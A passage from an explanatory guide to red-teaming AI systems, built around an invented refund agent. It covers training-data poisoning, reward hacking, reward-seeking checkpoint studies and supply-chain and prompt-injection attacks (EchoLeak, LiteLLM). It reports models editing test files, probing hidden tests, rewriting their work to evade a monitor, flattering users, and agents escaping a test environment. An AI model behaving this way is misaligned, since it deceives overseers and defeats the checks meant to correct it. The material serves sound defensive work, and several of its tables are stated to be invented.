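Graf and colleagues estimated that difficulty for comments on public websites. They found comment systems on 3.4% of 181,857 archived pages, then inserted test comments into saved copies of those pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for quality and language. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would need to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is not much work for a program. Poison in automated advertisements did not get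 in at all, because the extracted pages never included the advertisements' text.

The estimate covers one public set of filters, and AI companies keep their own filters private. It also assumes that a site with a comment box will accept an automated comment, but moderation may block it.

Faulty text from real campaigns has already reached Common Crawl. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents there from three addresses that serve bad material to crawlers. They also collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and had people check a sample, in which two-thirds of the code contained a fault such as broken logic. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code, because the filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it does what it should. For text, changing only the format of one tool's nonsense pages raised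 the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 16.4% to 91.9%. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on this material, so they could not say what harm it does.

Filters built to find poisoned data have a mixed record. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) simulated volunteer contributions by mixing 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 good ones. Most of the screening methods found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half. Results were better for captioned images, where a filter called *TraceGuard* (2026) suppressed many different attacks and kept more clean data than some rivals, though its designers say it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts to it. Text from other models is a particular worry because Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, got poisoned data past 11 data-stage defences, including one in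 which another model paraphrased every example.

### Tracing, planting and removing

A data red team starts by asking where the data came from. For every batch, the developer should be able to say who supplied it and when, who could have changed it, which filters it went through and where copies of it went. Comparing a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with one recorded earlier shows whether the file has changed. *Arya Forge* (2026) describes an audit of ten sets of financial training data that compared fingerprints, record counts and lists of sources. The audit could not establish who owned the data. The paper also warns that a record can pass every check and still be false.

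The red team can test the paperwork in both directions. It picks 50 training records at random and asks staff to find the original of each, then picks a source and asks for every record that came from it. For the shop, a good source to pick would be complaints imported from an online marketplace, because the customers' names and order numbers may have changed during the import. Fingerprints alone would not be enough here. Poison Fountain writes new text for every visitor, so Zhang and colleagues could identify its pages only from records of where Common Crawl had collected them.

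Next, the team plants harmless marked records in a test copy of the data and follows them through the checks. Suppose the shop's testers write 200 complaints about the Brindle, a kettle that does not exist, and give each a searchable order number. They vary the wording and submit the complaints by the same route as real ones. They also follow 200 genuine complaints for comparison. The results below are invented.

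| What happened to the record | Planted complaints | Genuine complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate removal discarded it | 22 | 20 |
| The spam filter discarded it | 30 | 29 |
| A clerk reading a sample rejected it | 8 | 1 |
| It reached the training set | 140 | 150 |

The checks missed 70% of the planted complaints, so the shop should replace its guess of 0.5 with 0.7. With 200 records, the true figure for complaints like these probably lies between 63% and 76%. Duplicate removal and the spam filter discarded planted and genuine complaints at almost the same rate, so neither separates false complaints from genuine ones. Only the clerk could do that, but few of the complaints reached the clerk.

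A planted-record test covers only the kinds of record the testers thought to plant, and a determined fraudster would write better complaints than theirs. It can also mislead a team that doesn't check how many planted records are left after filtering. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), which proposes marked records as a way to audit whether a company trains on private material, points out that filters and duplicate removal may delete some of them before training. If a model shows no sign of the marked records, it may never have been trained on them.

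The team should write a test for each fault it finds. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of Slovak web text, turned its findings into tests that developers can run on future versions of the corpus. Each test comes with a measured rate for the fault and a margin of error.

The last step is to remove a bad source and rebuild the model. "Unlearning" methods try to erase the effect of chosen data without retraining. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested them on poisoned models in 2025. *Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", reports that the methods often left the bad behaviour in place across several attacks and model designs. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that models retrained on clean data alone did not show the backdoor. A developer who has to be sure the bad behaviour is gone should therefore plan to retrain.

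The shop can rehearse this with its kettle. Testers train a copy of the agent on the contaminated data and check that it mentions the Brindle. If it doesn't, the rest of the test can't show whether the cleanup worked. Staff then delete the source, including backups and any summaries that another model made from it, and train the agent again from the supplier's original model. The new agent should show no knowledge of the Brindle and should still handle refunds properly. The testers record how long this took and which copies the staff missed.

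The shop cannot rebuild the supplier's model, but it can ask the supplier which sources went into it, whether the supplier saved a version before adding a suspect source, and how long retraining would take. If the supplier can't answer, it has probably never tried to remove a source's influence from the model.

### What a random check can find

Many teams would rather check the data by reading a sample, which can easily miss a small number of bad documents. Suppose 250 of 10 million documents are bad, and reviewers read 10,000 at random. Their chance of finding at least one bad document is 1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000, or about 22%. To have a 95% chance, they would need to read about 120,000 documents. At a minute each, that would take 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

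This assumes that reviewers recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only half, they need to read 240,000. Language models can't easily take over this job. When Zhang and colleagues asked six of them to label faults in Poison Fountain's output, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.92.

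A backdoor may need about the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors that make a model output gibberish. If so, the number of documents a reviewer must read to find one of them grows in proportion to the dataset. With the same 250 poisoned documents among a billion, a reviewer would have to read about 12 million, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

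A clean sample can therefore give false reassurance. If a check of 10,000 documents out of 10 million finds nothing wrong, we can be 95% confident only that the full set contains no more than about 3,000 bad ones. Sampling works much better on common faults. If 1% of the shop's complaints contain a telephone number that should not be there, reading 300 complaints gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

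Reviewers can find bad documents by reading far fewer if they know the source. If all 250 bad documents came from one supplier of 50,000, reviewers who checked that supplier separately would need to read only about 600. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found a single page of machine-made nonsense among more than 443 million documents in FineWeb because they knew which address had served it and when Common Crawl had crawled it. No random sample of a practical size would have found it.

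Most of the effort should therefore go into controlling sources, with spot checks for common faults. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to sites where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing old and new copies of a page to see what strangers have added. These controls can still fail, because an attacker can spread comments over thousands of unrelated sites and a trusted source can change hands. Hu and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee clean data, and that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence.

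The shop can control its own source more easily than the web. It could accept a complaint for training only if it matches a paid order and an employee has settled it, and use no more than two from each customer. A fraudster trying to plant 250 complaints would then need at least 125 customer accounts, each with a real purchase.

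## Testing the training process

A shop could train its refund agent on clean complaint records and still end up with an agent that gives away the shop's money. Fine-tuning on past complaints teaches the agent to imitate what employees wrote. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another AI model or an ordinary program. The score is called the reward, and each attempt is called an episode. The model learns whatever behaviour raises the reward, including behaviour the developer never meant to reward.

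Reading the data will not reveal a bad reward or several other faults. The grader may give high marks to wrong answers. A practice task may be easier to cheat on than to solve. An engineer may change a line of code or a setting without review. Someone may overwrite a saved model with an older one or one that an attacker has altered. Majumdar and colleagues add that an interrupted run or corrupted data can weaken a model in ways that nobody notices until it fails in use.

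### Reviewing the reward before the run

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

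The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although the company was researching related problems. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it released the update because the trial users had responded well.

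The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Afterwards it promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

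The user trial was a poor check on this change because the new reward and the trial both measured whether users liked the answers, so a model trained to win approval should do well on both. Reviewers can catch this on paper by listing each reward next to the test meant to expose its side effects and checking whether both depend on the same people's judgement. They should also test changes in combination. A team with three changes can train one model with all of them and three more that each leave one out. If the flattery disappears only when the ratings reward is missing, that reward is probably the cause.

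Reviewers can also work out how many points a lazy strategy would earn. Suppose that a fifth of all claims are false, and that the shop gives its agent 1 point for closing a complaint, 0.5 for a good customer rating, and −2 for a refund that an auditor judges wrong.

| | Agent pays every claim | Agent checks claims first |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints closed | 100% | 85% |
| Complaints with a good rating | 90% | 70% |
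| False claims paid, as a share of all claims | 20% | 2% |
| Average reward if auditors check 5% of refunds | 1.43 | 1.20 |
| Average reward if auditors check every refund | 1.05 | 1.16 |

If auditors checked 5% of refunds, training would push the agent towards paying everybody. The careful strategy earns more only if they check at least 70%. That would be expensive in a working shop but is easy in training, where the agent can practise on old complaints that employees have already settled.

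A large developer has far more practice tasks than anyone could check with a table like this. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a review of the tasks before training. The company looked for tasks that a model could pass by cheating and for instructions that conflicted with the scoring. It also looked for tasks in which gaining power or resources would help a model score well, and found none that were concerning. The main review led to many fixes, but Anthropic had not measured how well the review worked and knew that it had missed some faulty tasks.

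### Attacking the grader

Even a sensible reward depends on the grader that applies it. Testers can start with answers they know to be right and change one thing at a time. Making a reply longer, warmer or more confident should not affect its score much, but changing the refund amount should. If a polite refusal of a valid claim scores higher than a curt approval, the grader is putting tone above correctness. Testers should also submit blank answers, answers that complete only the part the grader checks, and, if the grader is a language model, answers that contain instructions to it.

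The grader for coding tasks is often a set of automatic tests, which a model may be able to access. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained on such tasks. Both learned to edit the test files instead of doing the work. Hiding the tests may not be enough, because the evaluation group METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. Testers should therefore try to read, change and switch off the scoring code using only the permissions the model will have.

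Some developers also run a monitor, a program that reads the episodes and looks for cheating. Anthropic tested the main part of its monitor on realistic examples. It caught about 90% of the tricks often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as severe if they had appeared in training. It was unreliable at catching models that did only the part of a task that counted towards the score, or that gave a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

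Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite some of the detected examples to look less suspicious. With one attempt at each, detection fell, but every example would still have raised a severe alarm. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and revise its work over up to ten rounds, about 40% of the examples would no longer have raised one. Anthropic calls the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor. A developer who rewarded a model for satisfying the monitor would give it many such rounds of practice.

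For the same reason, developers should not train a model on the test that revealed a fault. Anthropic says that when its monitors reveal a problem, staff build a small test that reproduces it and try out fixes on that test. They take the training examples for the fix from a third source. Because neither the monitors nor the small test has been used in training, staff can still use both to check whether the fix worked.

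### When a model learns to please its grader

Suppose the refund agent now refuses false claims. It may have learned to do what the shop wants, or to do whatever earns a high score. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. The two kinds of agent behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the shop wants, but they behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or when nobody is scoring.

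Samuel Marks and colleagues had built a case of this kind for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about what reward models, the AI models that act as graders, supposedly prefer. Højmark and colleagues report that the model then behaved in line with those preferences. This is the model whose hidden objective was found by the team with deeper access but not by the team limited to outputs.

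A clean result from output-only testing is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned to aim for. The audit can't show how much each kind of access helps, because it involved one model with one planted objective, and the teams may have differed in skill or luck. It may also have been easier than a natural case, because the training data included documents about the preferences the model had learned to serve, which a team with access to the data could find. If a model becomes a reward-seeker by accident, its training data might not contain any such documents.

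### Comparing saved versions

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, partly so that they can restart after a crash. Testers can also use checkpoints to find out when a behaviour began. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3 to test whether reward-seeking increased.

The researchers changed what the model had learned about its grader. They had a language model write two sets of invented memos, articles and papers, thousands of documents in all. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards code written with single quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones. The other set reverses the two preferences. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on each set and gave both copies the same coding tasks. If each copy tends to use the marks that the grader rewards in its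 documents, the grader has more influence on the model than the leadership does.

The documents had to describe two parties with conflicting preferences because, in early trials that mentioned only one party, the models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one trial that did this, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and then followed the user's preference.

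On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the researchers set it against. When they set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little. The grader's influence clearly rose in two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed in the other two.

The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

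| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The honesty of the late copy with the 9% rate depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, but a tester who saw only that copy would have thought it the most honest of the four. A second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

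These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. They also come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method did pass a useful check on Redwood's two cheating models. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points in one, compared with 33 in its original, and 15 points in the other, compared with 2. But the researchers had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, so a developer who tried the method on a new model and found no reward-seeking could not be sure that it had worked.

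*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the shorter account of the work, urges developers to check for reward-seeking during training, not only after release. OpenAI's research on models that reason about how they are being tested gives another reason to start early, since a model may stop stating this reasoning as training continues.

The shop can use a simpler test to compare its own checkpoints. It keeps 300 settled complaints, 100 of them false, out of training. Each checkpoint decides all 300, and staff check the decisions against the right answers. The results here are invented.

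| Checkpoint | Grader's average score out of 100 | Complaints decided correctly | False claims paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 61 | 74% | 22 of 100 |
| After 200 steps | 70 | 81% | 15 of 100 |
| After 400 steps | 78 | 83% | 14 of 100 |
| After 600 steps | 86 | 77% | 31 of 100 |

The grader's score rises throughout, but after step 400 the agent starts paying more false claims. The increase, from 14 to 31 in 100, is too large to be explained by chance. The shop should go back to the step-400 version and read the episodes that followed it, starting with those that scored highest. A team that had kept only the final model could tell that it paid too many false claims, but not when this began.

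Comparing a model with an earlier model's checkpoints can show how much harm a training error did. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 report. Anthropic had made a set of training conversations in which the model has already misbehaved, to teach it to admit misbehaviour. A bug gave the misbehaviour the same weight as the confession, and the model learned both. When testers supplied the start of a harmful reply, this model continued it about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a similar point in training. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the error.

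These comparisons are only reliable if each test uses the right checkpoint. When the developer saves a checkpoint, it should record the file's fingerprint and the code, data and settings that produced it, then check the fingerprint before every test. If an approved checkpoint behaves well in testing but badly in the live product, the software that serves it may be at fault.

### An error that lasted several models

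Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors check this text for signs of bad intent. If the grader also has access to it, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make the text less useful to the monitors. Anthropic meant to keep the reasoning hidden from the grader, but in April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had given the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and some science and mathematics. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

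By August, Anthropic had lowered its estimate for Mythos Preview to 5.1%, but it had also found leaks in other models. The leaks affected 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company launched two months after the first disclosure. More than once, Anthropic had believed almost all the leaks were gone and then found another. According to thezvi, Anthropic thinks the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

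Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests two checks that could have found the error. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the model's written reasoning.) The first is to read 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. If 8% contain reasoning, a reader who knows it should not be there has over a 99.9% chance of spotting at least one. At 0.2%, the August estimate for Opus 4.6, the chance is 18%, and the reader would need about 1,500 examples to have a 95% chance. The second is to change only the reasoning in an episode and check whether the score changes. This works better for rare leaks because a program can do it on a large scale.

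Redwood Research guessed that noticing the error in the earlier models would have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks. Redwood is an outsider and admits in its post that it is speculating about how Anthropic works. It suspects that many groups were building practice tasks and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them.

### Planting a fault in a practice run

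A developer can find out whether its reviews work by planting a harmless fault in a small training run. The run uses a test copy of the training system, and its model never reaches a customer. The engineers know that such tests happen but not when. One manager knows what the fault is and can end the test. For the refund agent, the faults might be these:

| Planted fault | What gives it away | Check that should catch it |
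|---|---|---|
| The grader adds a point to any reply that mentions Tuesday | The agent keeps mentioning Tuesday | Grader tests, or reading the replies |
| The grader receives the agent's written reasoning | Altering the reasoning changes the score | Reading a sample of what the grader receives |
| An engineer changes a training setting without approval | The settings in use differ from the approved ones | Comparing settings before the run |
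| Someone saves an old checkpoint under a new one's name | The fingerprint does not match | Checking fingerprints before each test |

The team should plant one fault at a time and confirm that it has an effect before the reviews begin. The manager then lets the usual reviews go ahead and records who noticed the fault, how long it took and what they did about it. Some practice runs should contain no planted fault, because reviewers who know about the tests may start reporting everything that looks odd.

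Catching all four faults would show that the checks run and that people act on them. It would be weaker evidence that they can catch subtle faults, such as a reward that slightly favours agreeable answers, so later rounds should be harder. The numbers of faults caught and missed can also help estimate how many real faults remain. A fault counts as caught only if the engineer who notices it tells someone, because otherwise a real training run would have continued.

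## Testing the software around the model

A language model can only produce text. Other programs pass complaints to the refund agent, look up the orders and send the money, and a fault in one of them can cost the shop as much as a fault in the model.

### The parts and how they fail

Developers build these programs largely from packages, which are pieces of code that other people wrote. One package often installs several more, so developers may be running code from people they have never heard of. In a supply chain attack, someone tampers with a component such as a package and waits for others to install it.

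Opening a model file can also be dangerous. A common format called pickle can hold commands as well as the model's numbers, and the computer runs those commands as it opens the file, before anyone tests the model's answers. NVIDIA's red team suggests letting researchers use pickles but blocking them everywhere else, and converting each model to a safer format before it goes live.

Serving software, which runs the model and passes requests to it, sometimes gives anyone access. NVIDIA warns that MLflow, a program for tracking models and experiments, has no login by default. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of about 3,000 copies of LiteLLM that anyone could reach from the internet. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets one application use models from many companies. Nearly one in ten of the copies accepted a default master key or needed no key.

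Many assistants also search a store of documents and add what they find to the model's prompt. The search can return a record the user has no right to see, as the pharmacy's database did, or a document in which an outsider has hidden instructions. The tools a model calls may be able to do more than the job requires. For example, a refund tool might also let the model change a customer's bank details.

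All these parts need passwords and keys, which can end up in unexpected places. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug involving guardrails, which are filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. Some custom guardrails could make the gateway copy users' keys into its logs, where anyone with access to the logs could read them.

### Microsoft's review of 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team carried out between 2021 and October 2024. The operations covered over 100 products, some of them standalone models and others complete applications. The team describes each attack under five headings, which the table applies to an invented example from the review and to one of its real cases.

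| Heading | Email assistant (invented) | Video service (real) |
|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that summarises a user's email | An AI application that processes video |
| Actor | A scammer | A hostile user |
| Methods | Hide instructions in an email | Upload a specially made video file |
| Weakness | The model treats the email's text as instructions | The service uses an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program |
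| Impact | The user clicks a link that steals data or installs malware | The attacker could reach internal systems and gain extra permissions |

The actor need not be hostile. The team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

The attack on the video service exploited an old copy of FFmpeg and did not involve the model. FFmpeg had a known type of flaw that let a crafted file make the server send requests inside its own network. The service's operators installed a newer version and moved FFmpeg to an isolated environment with no network access. The isolation is probably more valuable than the update, because it also limits what an attacker can do with the next flaw in FFmpeg.

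Bullwinkel and colleagues draw eight lessons from the operations:

1. Start from what the system can do and where people will use it. Hiding instructions in a code that a small model cannot read is a waste of time, and the same model can do more harm summarising patient records than helping with fiction.
2. Simple attacks often work as well as mathematical ones, which usually need full access to the model. One model refused illegal requests in text but often complied when testers wrote them on an image.
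3. Red-teaming differs from benchmarking. A benchmark measures kinds of harm that people already know about, whereas a red team can discover new ones. Microsoft's team built an automated scammer that could hold a spoken conversation, for instance, to see how persuasive a model could be.
4. Automation lets a team cover more ground. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT rewrites prompts, runs attacks and scores the answers.
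5. People are still necessary. A model can score an answer for hate speech, but judging medical advice or a reply to someone in distress takes a person with the right knowledge.
6. Harms such as bias are common and hard to measure, partly because people disagree about what counts as harm.
7. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones.
8. The work never ends. A team can only keep testing and repairing until an attack costs more than it is worth.

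The review does not count how often each kind of weakness turned up, so the second lesson rests on the judgement of people who have seen many cases, not on a measured rate. The operations also ended before companies gave agents as much freedom as they do now, so the review may understate how much a model's permissions matter.

### An email that Copilot obeyed

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. In 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of a security company, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak what it had read by sending an employee one email containing a prompt injection. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

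*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the employee did not have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot about an ordinary subject, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email along with genuine documents. It then followed the instructions in the email and put private data into a web address, which the employee's browser loaded automatically. The data could come from the chat history or any file Copilot had retrieved.

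Three defences failed. A filter for prompt injection missed the email because it read like a message to an employee and never mentioned AI. A rule that removed outside links did not recognise every way of writing one. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched outside pages on request. The second and third failures are ordinary software faults. Ravia traces the attack to a breach of least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access it needs. An email from outside the company had directed the model to data inside it.

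Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers. The timeline in the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) starts in January 2025, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

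Ravia writes that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no setting could have prevented the attack. But *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs' Q&A page, says companies can set Copilot to ignore outside email. Aim Labs also promotes its own protection against such attacks, so customers should try the available settings before deciding they need another product.

Researchers found that ChatGPT's Deep Research had a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, when connected to Gmail. The agent sent the data from its own servers, so the victim's company might have found no trace of the request in its logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after learning of it.

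### Two attacks on LiteLLM

The first attack on LiteLLM, in March 2026, began with Trivy, a program that checks software for weaknesses. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how attackers redirected Trivy users to a malicious release on 19 March. LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, and the attackers obtained a key for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. On 24 March they uploaded two versions containing malware that collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the project's normal release process. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the same campaign through several other developer tools.

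PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the newest version, so many computers would have downloaded the malware without anyone choosing to update. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes between the upload and the block on downloads. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the package repository and published a full timeline.

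The malware might have lasted much longer if it had been better written. A mistake in its code made it keep starting new copies of itself until user Callum McMahon's computer ran out of memory, which helped to expose it. Willison (2026) describes how McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to confirm the problem in an isolated environment, then reported it to PyPI. PyPI received 13 reports in all, the first of them 79 minutes after the upload.

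LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, brought in outside investigators and compared earlier releases with the source code. It told affected users to replace every secret on their machines. Its official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was safe because it specified an exact version of each package. LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process with isolated stages and stricter checks, and began signing its container images so users could check where they came from.

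In October an unidentified attacker used that release process to publish malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the system and found a token, a kind of digital pass, for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account and gave control of everything in it, although the agents needed only to propose changes to code.

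The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, to speed up bug fixes, LiteLLM had let any two engineers start and approve a release. The attacker therefore used one engineer's token to start a release and the other's to approve it. Wang adds that the owner's token could have removed the restriction anyway.

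The malicious version appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00 and had it blocked on PyPI by 13:23. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because staff had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a related breach by 26 October.

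Checking signatures would not have protected users in October, because LiteLLM's own system had built and signed the malware. A signature shows who released a file but doesn't show that the file is safe. A waiting period would have protected users both times, because the malicious versions lasted only hours. PyPI recommends setting installation tools to ignore any package less than, say, three days old. If everyone waited, fewer users would discover malware by accident, as McMahon did, but security researchers would still scan new packages. Urgent security fixes have to be exempt from the wait.

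### Running the test

The shop's testers first agree on rules, including the usual limits on scope and publication. They also need a test copy with invented customers and a payment tool that records refunds without sending money. The copy should have no open route to the internet, since OpenAI's agents have escaped one testing environment and breached Hugging Face. The testers get a supplier's written permission before touching its servers. A tester who finds a working key reports it without exploring what it gives access to.

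Next, they list every package, model file and outside service, with its exact version, its source and the person who updates it. They compile the list from the running machines, not the design documents. When attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package in May 2026, LiteLLM's maintainers knew their code never loads that package, so they could tell users they were safe. The shop can rehearse for such an attack by naming a package at random and timing how long staff take to find every place it runs.

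The testers can also check how new components enter the system. They put a harmless new version of one of the shop's own packages where the build system looks for updates and see whether the build system installs it without approval. A lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of each package, should prevent that. They then try to load a harmless pickle file on the test copy of the live system, which should refuse it.

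The third job is to find out what the agent's account is allowed to do. The testers list everything the account can read, change or send, and ask staff to justify each item. They also try every key that the shop's records describe as cancelled. That test takes minutes, and at LiteLLM it could have found the forgotten master key at any time in the four and a half months before the attacker used it.

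Then the testers trace untrusted text from where it enters the system to the actions it can cause. Text from outsiders can reach the refund agent through complaints, attached photographs, product reviews and order notes from the online marketplace. The testers put a harmless instruction in each of these, such as a request to end the reply with the word "lighthouse". If the agent obeys, text from that source can steer it. If it doesn't, a better-worded instruction might still work.

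For each source, the testers note what private data the agent can read at the same time and every way that data could leave, including through an image that loads automatically in the customer's browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes EchoLeak as a combination of an outsider's email, access to company data, a model that follows instructions in the text it retrieves, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped the leak. A developer can usually cut off access to data or block a way out more reliably than it can stop a model from following those instructions.

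Finally, the testers check the limits on the agent's permissions separately from its behaviour. If they send the agent 500 hostile messages and no money leaves, the model may never have called the payment tool, so they still don't know whether the tool would have blocked a payment. They therefore bypass the model and send requests straight to the tools, using the agent's account. The results below are invented.

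| Request | Should the tool allow it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £150 to the card that paid | Yes | Paid |
| Refund £250 without approval | No | Refused |
| Refund £50 to a different card | No | Refused |
| Refund the same £150 order twice | No | Paid twice |
| Open the order of a customer who has not complained | No | Opened |
| Raise the approval limit | No | Refused |

Two limits are missing. The payment tool checks the size of each refund but not whether the shop has already refunded the order, so a fraudster who tricked the agent could collect the same refund repeatedly. The order database lets the agent read any customer's record. The shop can fix both faults in ordinary software, so the limits would hold even if a complaint tricked the agent.

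The testers then put the model back and send each hostile message many times, recording both what the agent requests and what the tools allow. If the agent asks for 12 forbidden refunds and the payment tool blocks all 12, the shop has lost no money, but it knows that it depends entirely on the tool to stop such refunds.

### Ordinary security testing under a new name?

Much of this is ordinary security work. The attacks on LiteLLM would have worked on a package that had nothing to do with AI, and any payment system could use the permission test. Component lists, locked versions, narrow permissions and quickly revoking leaked keys all apply unchanged to AI systems. An organization that has neglected these practices should probably put them in place before it hires anyone to write hostile prompts.

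Developers cannot repair prompt injection the way they repair ordinary software flaws. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys. SQL injection lets an attacker's text run as a database command, and programmers prevent such flaws by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model does not separate instructions from data in this way. Developers can filter what it reads or train it to give some instructions priority, but Bullwinkel and colleagues say such measures reduce the risk without eliminating it. They advise assuming that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has access to. Better models may not help either, since the team found that larger versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 were generally better at following instructions, which may also make a model easier to misuse.

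Passing a test is also weaker evidence when the same input can produce different answers. A payment tool that rejects a £250 refund today should reject it tomorrow, unless someone changes the tool. But if the agent resists the same hostile message in all 50 trials, its true failure rate on that message could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Another wording might succeed far more often, and the supplier's next update could change both rates. The shop therefore has to repeat the behaviour tests whenever the model or its instructions change.

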